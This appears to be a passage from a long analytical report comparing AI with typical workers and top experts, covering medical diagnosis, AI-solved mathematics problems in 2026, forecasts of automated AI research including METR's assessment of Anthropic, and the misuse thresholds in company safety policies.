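The 1996 algorithm missed fewer cases than the average specialist but raised more than three times as many false alarms. A clinic in a town without an eye specialist might have accepted that, but a hospital that had to examine all 149 healthy people might not have. Google's algorithm was the first that Johnson judged equal to specialists on both measures together, although at this setting it still raised slightly more false alarms than their average. The studies used different sets of images, so small differences between their results mean little.

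Johnson says machines took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates given for the first algorithm and Google's are 20 years apart. Either way, machines stayed close to expert level for a long time without clearly passing it.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. This was a reasonable forecast for single tasks. CheXNet beat most of the radiologists in its study a year later.

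Hinton's 2016 remark failed as a forecast about the occupation. In 2025, US hospitals were struggling to fill radiology posts, training programmes offered a record number of places, and radiologists were among the best-paid doctors in the country. Hinton said that year that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis.

That qualification matters because radiologists do much more than read images. They advise on which scan a patient needs, discuss the results with surgeons, and perform procedures such as guiding a needle into a tumour. Reading images also involves more than most software does, including comparing a scan with earlier ones. A program that looks for pneumonia may detect it very well but not check for a broken rib or an unexpected shadow on the same X-ray.

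Liability raises the standard further. Suppose a hospital pays a radiologist $30 to read a scan, the software is free, and a missed cancer costs the hospital $500,000 in damages. If the software misses one more cancer than the radiologist in every 10,000 scans, the extra misses cost an average of $50 per scan, and the radiologist is cheaper. A hospital may also keep the radiologist when the software is just as accurate, if its insurer won't cover a diagnosis that no doctor has signed.

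Rising demand can use up the time that AI does save. If reading images takes up 40% of radiologists' hours and AI halves that time, the department needs 20% fewer hours per scan. A 25% increase in scans would keep all of them fully employed. Ageing populations need more scans anyway, and quicker results give doctors a reason to order more.

Radiologists' jobs may not always be safe. Their other tasks will protect them less if software learns to read any scan and write the whole report, and liability will protect them less if courts and insurers come to trust the software. But the typical-worker threshold, applied to one task, gave a date that was wrong by many years for the job as a whole. The top-expert threshold would have been no more accurate if applied in the same way.

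### Microsoft's test of general diagnosis

Newer systems do more of a doctor's work than image readers did. In October 2026, *Science* published a study by Microsoft of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the results and settle on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI announced the findings in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), a title that suggests the system is better than any human doctor.

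The Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) gives the main figures. The hardest cases were 304 published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and the more typical ones came from US emergency admissions.

| Correct diagnoses | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard cases, physicians without reference material | 83% | 22% |
| Very hard cases, physicians with textbooks and internet search | 83% | 36% |
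| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The physicians were generalists working alone. Specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard, and none took part, as Сизов (2026) points out in the Ukrainian report *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*. A 36% score on a rare disease outside one's field is a poor measure of what medicine can do. The study is good evidence that AI has passed the typical generalist at this kind of puzzle, but it doesn't show how AI compares with the best specialist or a hospital team.

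For many patients the generalist is still the right comparison, because no specialist is available. Dominic King, who works on health at Microsoft AI, called the growing gap between the supply of medical expertise and demand for it the biggest problem in health care. Where that gap is large, a system like this might mainly serve people who would otherwise wait or go without care, and displace few doctors.

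Much of the improvement came from better underlying models, and the panel arrangement added to the gains. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 produced the best results. The system also kept the estimated cost of tests down. But the patients were simulated, with all the relevant facts on file, whereas a real patient may forget a symptom or refuse a test. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes. A correct diagnosis helps only if it changes the treatment. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients, which should better show whether hospitals can use the system.

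### The problems that AI solved in 2026

The concern about simulated patients doesn't apply to mathematics, because a valid proof is the finished product. According to Williams, AI worked through some of the field's best-known problems within six months.

- In May, OpenAI announced that a model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which is about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane.
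- In September, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of fluids.
- In October, OpenAI released 706 significant results at once. Mathematicians call this "The Drop".
- On November 20, the day Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, also announced a stronger result on Navier–Stokes.

Navier–Stokes and Riemann are two of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) notes that people had solved only one of the seven by the start of 2026.

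The speed surprised close observers. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

How far this puts AI ahead of the top humans is less clear than the list suggests. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge, himself an expert, guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together. Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Hours after the announcement, another mathematician made public a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Other mathematicians are still checking it, but if it is correct, Masullo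 had got about as far alone as Alpöge had with Claude.

*Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future* (Chu, 2026) reports that companies set thousands of AI agents to work on a single problem, so the contest is also uneven in numbers. A theorem is just as valuable if it takes thousands of attempts to find, but finding one that way wouldn't make any single system a better scientist than Einstein.

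### Proofs without understanding

The Riemann proof is certain but nearly impossible to read. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge tried to turn the code into ordinary mathematics and ended up with more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians had long assumed that the hypothesis was true and wanted a proof largely because they expected it to contain new ideas.

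This is the central complaint of *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), a declaration published on September 11, two months before the Riemann proof. Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accept that AI can solve major open problems in many areas. They object to companies using those problems as a benchmark, because they see solving a problem as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

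After a proof appeared, other mathematicians used to study it, simplify it and connect it to earlier work, until a student could learn it from a textbook. Companies often announce AI results in a rush, without isolating the new method or crediting the people whose ideas it builds on. The medallists fear that if results arrive faster than anyone can absorb them, mathematicians will never fully develop the ideas or pass them on to the next generation.

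More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but replies that what counts as understanding has changed before. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, which was already more than any one person could absorb. He argues that groups of mathematicians can interpret AI's proofs as they interpreted that one.

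In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), Oxford mathematician András Juhász admits he fears for mathematicians' jobs, including his own, but thinks many critics confuse that fear with the purpose of research. He argues that mathematicians should protect people's ability to understand mathematics, but shouldn't keep problems unsolved to preserve a familiar way of working.

As in chess, the disagreement depends on what the buyer wants. An engineer who needs to know whether a formula holds can use an unreadable proof. A university may want people who can explain the formula, teach it and ask the next question, and a 17-million-line file can't replace them, though the university could decide that it needs fewer of them.

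### What has changed for mathematicians

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had some immediate effects on mathematics. Hundreds of papers and books had explored what would follow if the hypothesis were true, and theorems that assumed it now hold without the assumption. Nobody has yet shown an effect on economic growth. Most mathematicians already expected the hypothesis to be true, so any practical use would probably have to come from ideas in the proof that nobody has yet drawn out.

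The effect on morale has been large. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that human mathematicians were "dethroned as the main theorem-proving entities". Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) describes a talk at Berkeley two days later by Ken Ono, who had left academia for an AI company. Ono told about 150 students and staff that their profession might not exist by the time the students graduated. The audience responded with anger and many questions.

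*Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, the people with the most at stake. Three graduate students at MIT planned it for their own department, but it spread, and 268 people at almost 60 institutions answered. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI released its 706 results, and therefore well before the Riemann proof.

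- Nearly 70% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics.
- More than three-quarters said the pace of AI had reduced their motivation for research, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese report on the survey.
- 76.3% expected more difficulty in getting an academic post, according to Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026).
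- More than half of those who used AI in their research disliked using it.
- About 17% paid $200 a month for the most expensive version of ChatGPT.

The last two figures are related. DeepTech attributes the spending mainly to fear of falling behind in the race to publish. Young mathematicians compete for posts against people who use AI, so many pay for it even though they would rather not need it.

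The survey can't show how common these views are among all young mathematicians, because worried people may have been more likely to answer and share it. It also measures intentions, and some of those who say they may leave will stay. Universities fill most posts on a yearly cycle, so a fall in hiring after September would hardly show yet. But people can leave an occupation before employers cut any jobs. If talented students choose other careers because they expect no future in mathematics, AI will have reduced the number of mathematicians without taking over their posts.

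A list of published theorems used to be good evidence of a mathematician's ability, but it is much weaker evidence when a model can produce a decent result within an hour. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) want departments to rely more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring when they hire and train people. They expect AI to redirect the profession rather than make it obsolete. Mathematicians would spend more time interpreting AI's results, repairing the existing literature and explaining it to others.

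Departments can make those changes, but they don't control how many mathematicians society will pay for. Most academic mathematicians also teach, and AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis without replacing them in calculus classes. Research posts are less protected because the people who hold them compete partly on the theorems they prove. Teaching could keep many mathematicians employed while the research that drew them to the job shrinks.

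## AI systems doing AI research

A better way of training AI improves the next AI model, unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. If a model helps its developers find a better training method, its successor should be more helpful still, and the next discovery may take less time. Forecasters call this loop recursive self-improvement. It is the main reason many of them care about AI that surpasses the best human researchers, since a company or country whose AI kept speeding up its own development could get far ahead of its rivals within months.

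AI research consists largely of experiments. A researcher may suspect, for example, that a model learns more from its hardest exercises if they come last in training. An engineer writes the code and uses the company's chips to train one small model with the new order and another with the old one. The researcher then decides whether to drop the idea, change it or test it on a larger model. AI can speed up the coding and might eventually make the decisions, but the experiments still need chips, so even a thousand extra researchers would add little if they all had to wait for the same machines.

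The loop may also slow down. Better AI makes research more productive, but researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Suppose AI's capabilities double in 12 months. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, the next two take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and in theory an unlimited number fit into five years. If each takes 20% longer, the third doubling takes more than 17 months, and progress slows even though AI does more and more of the work.

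### AC, SAR and TED-AI

The *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates this loop. It was built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. The model tracks several milestones as AI takes over first coding and then the choice of experiments, and finally improves itself without human researchers.

| Milestone | What it requires | Human standard |
| --- | --- | --- |
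| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | The company's coding staff as a whole |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would choose the AI over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI | The best AI researchers |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher (SIAR) | The AI leads the company's top researcher by twice as much as that person leads the median researcher | Well beyond the best AI researcher |
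| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | The AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The best experts in every field |

AC doesn't correspond to any percentile of programmers. A company could prefer AI to its engineers even if its best engineers still wrote better code, because it could run thousands of copies of the AI day and night. SAR is a top-human threshold, but only for one occupation. TED-AI extends the same standard to law, medicine, management and all other cognitive work.

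### How far away is an Automated Coder?

The model originally estimated AC's arrival from METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. METR at first found that the time horizon doubled every 7 months. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, *METR Time Horizons* put the pace in early 2026 at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It also predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027.

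Nobody knows how long a time horizon AI would need to replace a company's programmers, a milestone called Automated Coder (AC). *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo had required AI to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person three years. He lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With the four-month doubling time he assumed, this change moved his AC forecast about six months earlier. Forecasters also disagree about whether the trend will speed up as tasks get longer, which can affect the forecast much more.

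By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Their simple version assumes that the extra speed (the uplift minus 1) doubles at a constant pace. If the uplift is now *U*<sub>0</sub>, the extra speed doubles every *d* months and AC requires an uplift of *U*<sub>AC</sub>, the remaining time is

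*d* log<sub>2</sub>((*U*<sub>AC</sub> − 1) / (*U*<sub>0</sub> − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20, which put AC 21 months away, in May 2028. With a present uplift of 1.2, AC would arrive almost a year later, and with an uplift of 4, about eight months earlier.

Both of those figures had some support. A METR experiment had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in April. After weighing all their methods, the three forecasters gave median dates for AC of November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). Lifland also gave a 10% chance that AC would arrive after October 2070.

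### What a top researcher is worth

Once AI does the coding, progress depends more on research taste, the ability to choose good experiments. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 large experiments a year. Faster coding can't raise that number, but choosing better experiments can make each one more valuable. The AI Futures Project estimates that a top researcher's taste is about 3.7 times as valuable as a median researcher's. As in other work where the best result matters most, many average researchers can't easily replace an excellent one, in this case because they would all have to share the same chips.

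The model places the top researcher about three standard deviations above the median, a level that roughly one researcher in 740 would reach if taste followed a bell curve. It assumes that each further standard deviation multiplies the value of taste by the same factor, about 1.55. At *z* standard deviations above the median, taste is therefore worth

3.7<sup>*z*/3</sup>

times as much as the median researcher's. Six standard deviations give a factor of about 14, and nine give about 50. Nine is where the definition of SIAR leads, since it adds twice the gap between the top and the median to the top researcher's own position.

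The figure of 3.7 comes from a survey of only 12 people, and the extrapolation magnifies any error in it. If the true figure were 3, nine standard deviations would give a factor of 27 instead of 50, and if it were 5, a factor of 125.

Even a perfect survey of researchers would be weak evidence about AI with better research taste than any person. On a bell curve, fewer than one person in a billion billion would be nine standard deviations above the median, so there is nobody to compare an AI at that level with. The gains from better taste might also have a limit. Some experiments are worth running because nobody can predict their results, and even a perfect judge would waste computing power on a few that fail. If a top researcher's choices capture a third of the value of the best possible ones, perfect taste would be worth 11 times as much as the median researcher's, however many standard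 deviations the AI gained.

Chess programs are far better than the best human players, which is evidence against a limit on AI ability just above the human range. But a chess program can examine millions of positions with little computing power, while an AI system doing AI research has to use scarce computing power to find out whether an idea works.

A standard deviation also measures differences between people, so it can't show how hard it is for AI to improve by one. The model needs a separate assumption about how quickly AI's taste improves with more research. If taste improves quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, better taste alone can make each doubling of capability faster than the last. In other simulations this acceleration fades, and further progress depends on getting more chips. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the model's parameters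 come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until late 2026, outsiders had little evidence about whether the loop had started. METR investigated Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 that year, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

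METR concluded that since October 2025, Anthropic had been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR said this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

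Unreleased models were important to the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could suggest a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged pace. The internal models make that reading much harder to defend.

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors had probably contributed more in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

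Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. The redactions include METR's reasons for the 80% figure. The result still deserves more weight than a company's account of itself, because METR was free to publish its main conclusions and took no payment from Anthropic. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so full disclosure might not have settled the question.

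Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is met if the earlier pace of progress doubles and AI automating research is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judged that Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in that review.

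### The November forecast

Five days after METR's assessment came out, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before. This follows roughly from METR's figures, because 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. In August, the chance of such a large effect by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the group's most aggressive.

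All six authors now expected SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. They also tried several ways to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR |
| --- | --- |
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
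| Extending the growth in research speedup per point of benchmark progress | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's data on the automation of its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of their own speedup | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods used independent data. All the methods rely on METR's estimate, Anthropic's internal data or staff self-reports. If Anthropic's recent progress turned out to be exaggerated, most of the dates would move later.

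The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Kokotajlo's median for AC then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April and to November 2027 in August. Lifland's median for AC was still January 2030 in August, but in November he expected SAR, a harder milestone, by the end of 2027. Revising a forecast is reasonable when an outcome with a 4% probability seems to have happened, but such an outcome may also mean the measurement was wrong.

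### Faster progress with ordinary taste

In the runs that match METR's estimate, AI is usually far below the top-human standard when progress speeds up. In the median case, AI's research taste in September 2026 is only as good as a median researcher's, and by November AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

This is possible because an AI company can keep its top researchers choosing the experiments and have such an AI write the code, run the tests and sort the results. If median researchers chose the experiments instead, each one would be worth only 27% as much on the model's scale.

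OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) described much the same division of labour. OpenAI said its AI had reached the level of a "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and chose which ideas and results to pursue. Many of OpenAI's staff had the impression that the tools were meaningfully speeding up research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

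The median-researcher level in those runs is an output of the model, and nobody has measured AI's research taste directly. The AI Futures Project selected the runs because they fit METR's estimate, so if that estimate is too high, the result for taste probably is too. But the conclusion that AI can speed up research well before it matches the best researchers doesn't depend on the exact level. METR (2026) had already made a similar point in May, when it criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that AI might speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

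The top-human threshold still matters later. People still do some steps at their old speed, which limits the overall gain, as in the growth model that Barak uses. AI that matched the best researchers would remove that limit. A forecaster who waits for SAR may therefore miss the start of the acceleration, but one who looks only at AI of ordinary ability may underestimate how large it could become.

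### Are researchers really ten times as fast?

Cotra argues in three steps that if AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more.

1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If each normally contributes half and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If software contributes two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.
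2. Better software takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of each. Tripling it through faster work alone then requires researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra allows for a range of four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need a growing speedup just to keep up the new pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the speedup needed by November 2026 is about ten.

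A tenfold speedup in this sense is like giving each researcher ten days of working time for every calendar day. This is worth far more than having ten times as many researchers, because people who work in parallel get in each other's way and have to wait for each other's results.

Anthropic's staff did report a speedup of about this size. In informal polls on the workplace messaging service Slack, they used emoji to estimate how much the latest model sped up their own work, and the estimates reached 12 in October 2026. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. In its May review, METR had also found that an earlier staff survey provided little information about risk, partly because the sample was small and because of how the questions were framed.

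Karthik Tadepalli argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that such figures can't be right. Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings and calculated that a sevenfold speedup of researchers would be enough to explain them. But a speedup that large would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to losing its best AI models. Tadepalli suspects that few of Anthropic's researchers would agree with either statement.

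The 91% follows from a formula by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to

*L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *C*<sup>0.45</sup>,

where *L* is research labour and *C* is computing power for experiments. Making labour seven times as productive multiplies progress by 7<sup>0.55</sup>, or 2.9. Cutting compute by 91% divides it by about the same amount.

OpenAI asked its own researchers similar questions for its second *Research acceleration* report, published on November 18, 2026. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same formula, that corresponds to a speedup of only about 1.3, which would make overall progress 10–12% faster.

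The estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work therefore differ by a factor of ten.

| Evidence from 2026 | Speedup |
| --- | --- |
| METR's experiment with software developers | 1.04–1.2 |
| OpenAI's survey, as converted by Tadepalli | About 1.3 |
| Anthropic's staff survey in April | 4 |
| Lines of code per Anthropic engineer, April to June | 8 |
| Anthropic's informal polls in October | 12 |

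Some of this spread comes from what each source measures. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and the study of 100,000 GitHub developers found the same gap between code and finished software. The reports also cover different months, and the models improved over that time. People may be more likely to remember the tasks on which AI helped most. Tadepalli took eight hours to write a review of METR's assessment that would probably have taken a working week without AI, but did not think this fivefold speedup applied to other work. The wording of the question may also matter, since someone who reports being "12 times" as productive might hesitate to claim a gain of 1,100%.

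The figure of 1.3 is based on answers from OpenAI's researchers, who compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, already a useful assistant, rather than with no AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 contributed. The answers also come from a different company, whose AI may have helped its researchers less. Tadepalli accepts that the true speedup was probably higher than 1.3, but not by much. In April, Greenblatt had argued in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that even a fourfold speedup of researchers seemed very unlikely at that point.

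### More chips for experiments

A smaller speedup would be easier to reconcile with METR's estimate if Anthropic had also run more experiments. METR ruled out training compute as the explanation but, as Tadepalli notes, not experimental compute. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend makes software progress about 37% faster and overall progress 24% faster, even if AI doesn't help the researchers.

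Tadepalli thinks Anthropic probably did increase its experimental compute, because a company whose researchers can test ideas faster has good reason to give them more chips. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), a follow-up from November 28, Tadepalli calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% if experimental compute grew in proportion to AI's help. In Greenblatt's formula, labour accounts for 55% of the extra software progress when labour and compute grow by the same factor. Taking 55% of METR's 80% puts AI's share at roughly 44%.

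This argument infers what Anthropic did from its incentives, not from data. METR saw internal data on compute that Tadepalli did not, and METR may have accounted for the experiments in evidence that Anthropic redacted. One could also argue that the extra experiments are partly due to AI, since Anthropic would have had less reason to run them without it.

The distinction still matters for the forecast, because a company can copy a better AI researcher thousands of times as soon as it has trained one, whereas chips for experiments take money, factories and electricity. If much of the acceleration came from extra chips, it will be harder to sustain, and a loop that runs on AI's own work is further away than the November forecast implies. Tadepalli also concludes that, in that case, rules limiting compute for research would be more effective than if AI's work were the main cause.

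Google DeepMind's recent results are another reason to doubt that better internal AI is already decisive. If it were, a company that started behind should have fallen further behind. DeepMind's best public model had been far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic six months earlier, but Gemini 4 roughly closed the gap. However, Tadepalli reads DeepMind's published results on research automation as closer to OpenAI's than to the acceleration METR described at Anthropic. This evidence is suggestive at best, because DeepMind has enormous computing resources, and OpenAI and Anthropic may have stronger models they haven't released.

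### From AI research to every other field

The forecast of TED-AI before 2028 also requires progress beyond SAR, which only has to be better than the best people at AI research. TED-AI has to match the best lawyers, diagnosticians, negotiators and engineers at their own intellectual work. In the AI Futures Project's model, further progress in AI research leads to TED-AI, but the group calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough.

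Tadepalli points out that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research, so they can't show that it would lead to superintelligence. Somebody who already believed it would stall before then has no reason to change their mind. Progress in other fields may depend on data that a company can't produce with its own chips. For example, learning which merger will succeed or which treatment plan a patient will follow may require years of outcomes.

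Supporters of the fast forecast can reply that better AI researchers would look for ways around this problem, such as methods that learn more from less data. Such methods are probably possible, since people learn new professions from far fewer examples than current models need, but it is unclear how long they would take to find. METR's estimate doesn't help much here either, because AECI covers well-specified tasks, where AI has improved fastest. The poor results on Epoch AI's own office work show that a model can excel at such tasks and still do worse than an ordinary employee on others.

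### What forecasters expected after parity

Before any of this evidence existed, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked in a 2025 pilot survey what would happen if AI matched top human researchers. The survey covered eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who had excellent records on other questions but no special knowledge of AI.

The main question was whether progress would become three times as fast. The survey measured progress by "effective compute", which combines more computing power with better algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one and its algorithms need half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

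| Median probability of a threefold acceleration | AI experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No condition | 20% | 8% |
| If AI does better than human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Supposing that AI beat people at month-long projects more than doubled the superforecasters' estimate but hardly changed the experts'. Neither group expected to learn much from AI beating people on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, partly because many of them expected that to happen by 2027 anyway. The experts reacted much more strongly to the condition that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers. In that case they considered a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

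METR later estimated that progress at Anthropic had sped up twofold. That is below the survey's threshold, and the estimate covers only one company and uses a different measure of progress. But the speedup came within about a year, and it apparently didn't require AI to replace the researchers.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the effects on society. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. The experts mostly took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform energy use. Many superforecasters doubted that even AGI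 would have such effects soon, because of technical and physical barriers and because people would intervene.

There were only 18 participants, and their answers sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude, so another sample could easily have produced different medians. The disagreement is still informative because it remained even when both groups assumed the same rate of AI progress. Power stations take years to build, even if the AI designing them is better than the best engineer.

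## Cyber and biological misuse: helping novices or surpassing experts

People could use AI to attack others, contributing to a catastrophe even if AI doesn't speed up its own development. A system well below the level of the best experts could give thousands of people abilities they lacked before, while one beyond that level could let a single group do something nobody has ever done. AI companies' safety policies contain low and high thresholds to cover both possibilities.

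Even the lower threshold, helping novices, differs from the typical-worker threshold. Forecasts about jobs compare a machine with the worker it might replace, while forecasts about misuse compare a person who has AI with the same person without it. A system that knew only as much chemistry as a novice wouldn't help a novice, so AI has to know much more than its user to be dangerous in unskilled hands. The support assistant similarly helped newcomers by passing on the best agents' replies.

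### Where the companies draw the lines

Anthropic's current thresholds are in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on December 2. OpenAI's thresholds are in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from April 2025. OpenAI was still applying them in September 2026, although it had announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, covers Google DeepMind's models.

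| Threshold | Whom the AI helps | What it makes possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and using it |
| Anthropic, new chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Doing the work for which it would have needed the specialist |
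| OpenAI, biology, "High" | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, biology, "Critical" | An expert, or nobody | An expert develops a highly dangerous new threat, or the AI completes the whole process without people |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
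| OpenAI, cyber, "High" | No group named | Removing the bottlenecks that limit the number of attacks |
| OpenAI, cyber, "Critical" | No group named | Breaking into many well-protected systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Google, cyber | No group named | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

The novices in these policies have more training than the median adult, so AI could cross the low threshold while most people still couldn't use it to make a weapon.

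Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is close to the top-human standard. To meet it, AI would have to substitute for a type of specialist that numbers perhaps a few hundred worldwide. The team lacking that specialist might already have millions of dollars and scientists with recent doctorates from leading universities. AI would not have to surpass every expert, because the team needs a substitute for only one specialist.

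The March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy described the high end differently, adding a threshold for AI that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop such weapons (Anthropic, 2026). A state programme that already employs trained scientists gains little from advice written for novices. It gains more from AI that can replace a specialist it failed to recruit, the capability that the current wording describes.

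The cyber thresholds don't mention a human standard. They are based on whether an AI system can do the thing that causes the harm, as the third group of forecasters recommends. Parts of the companies' thresholds for automated AI research work the same way.

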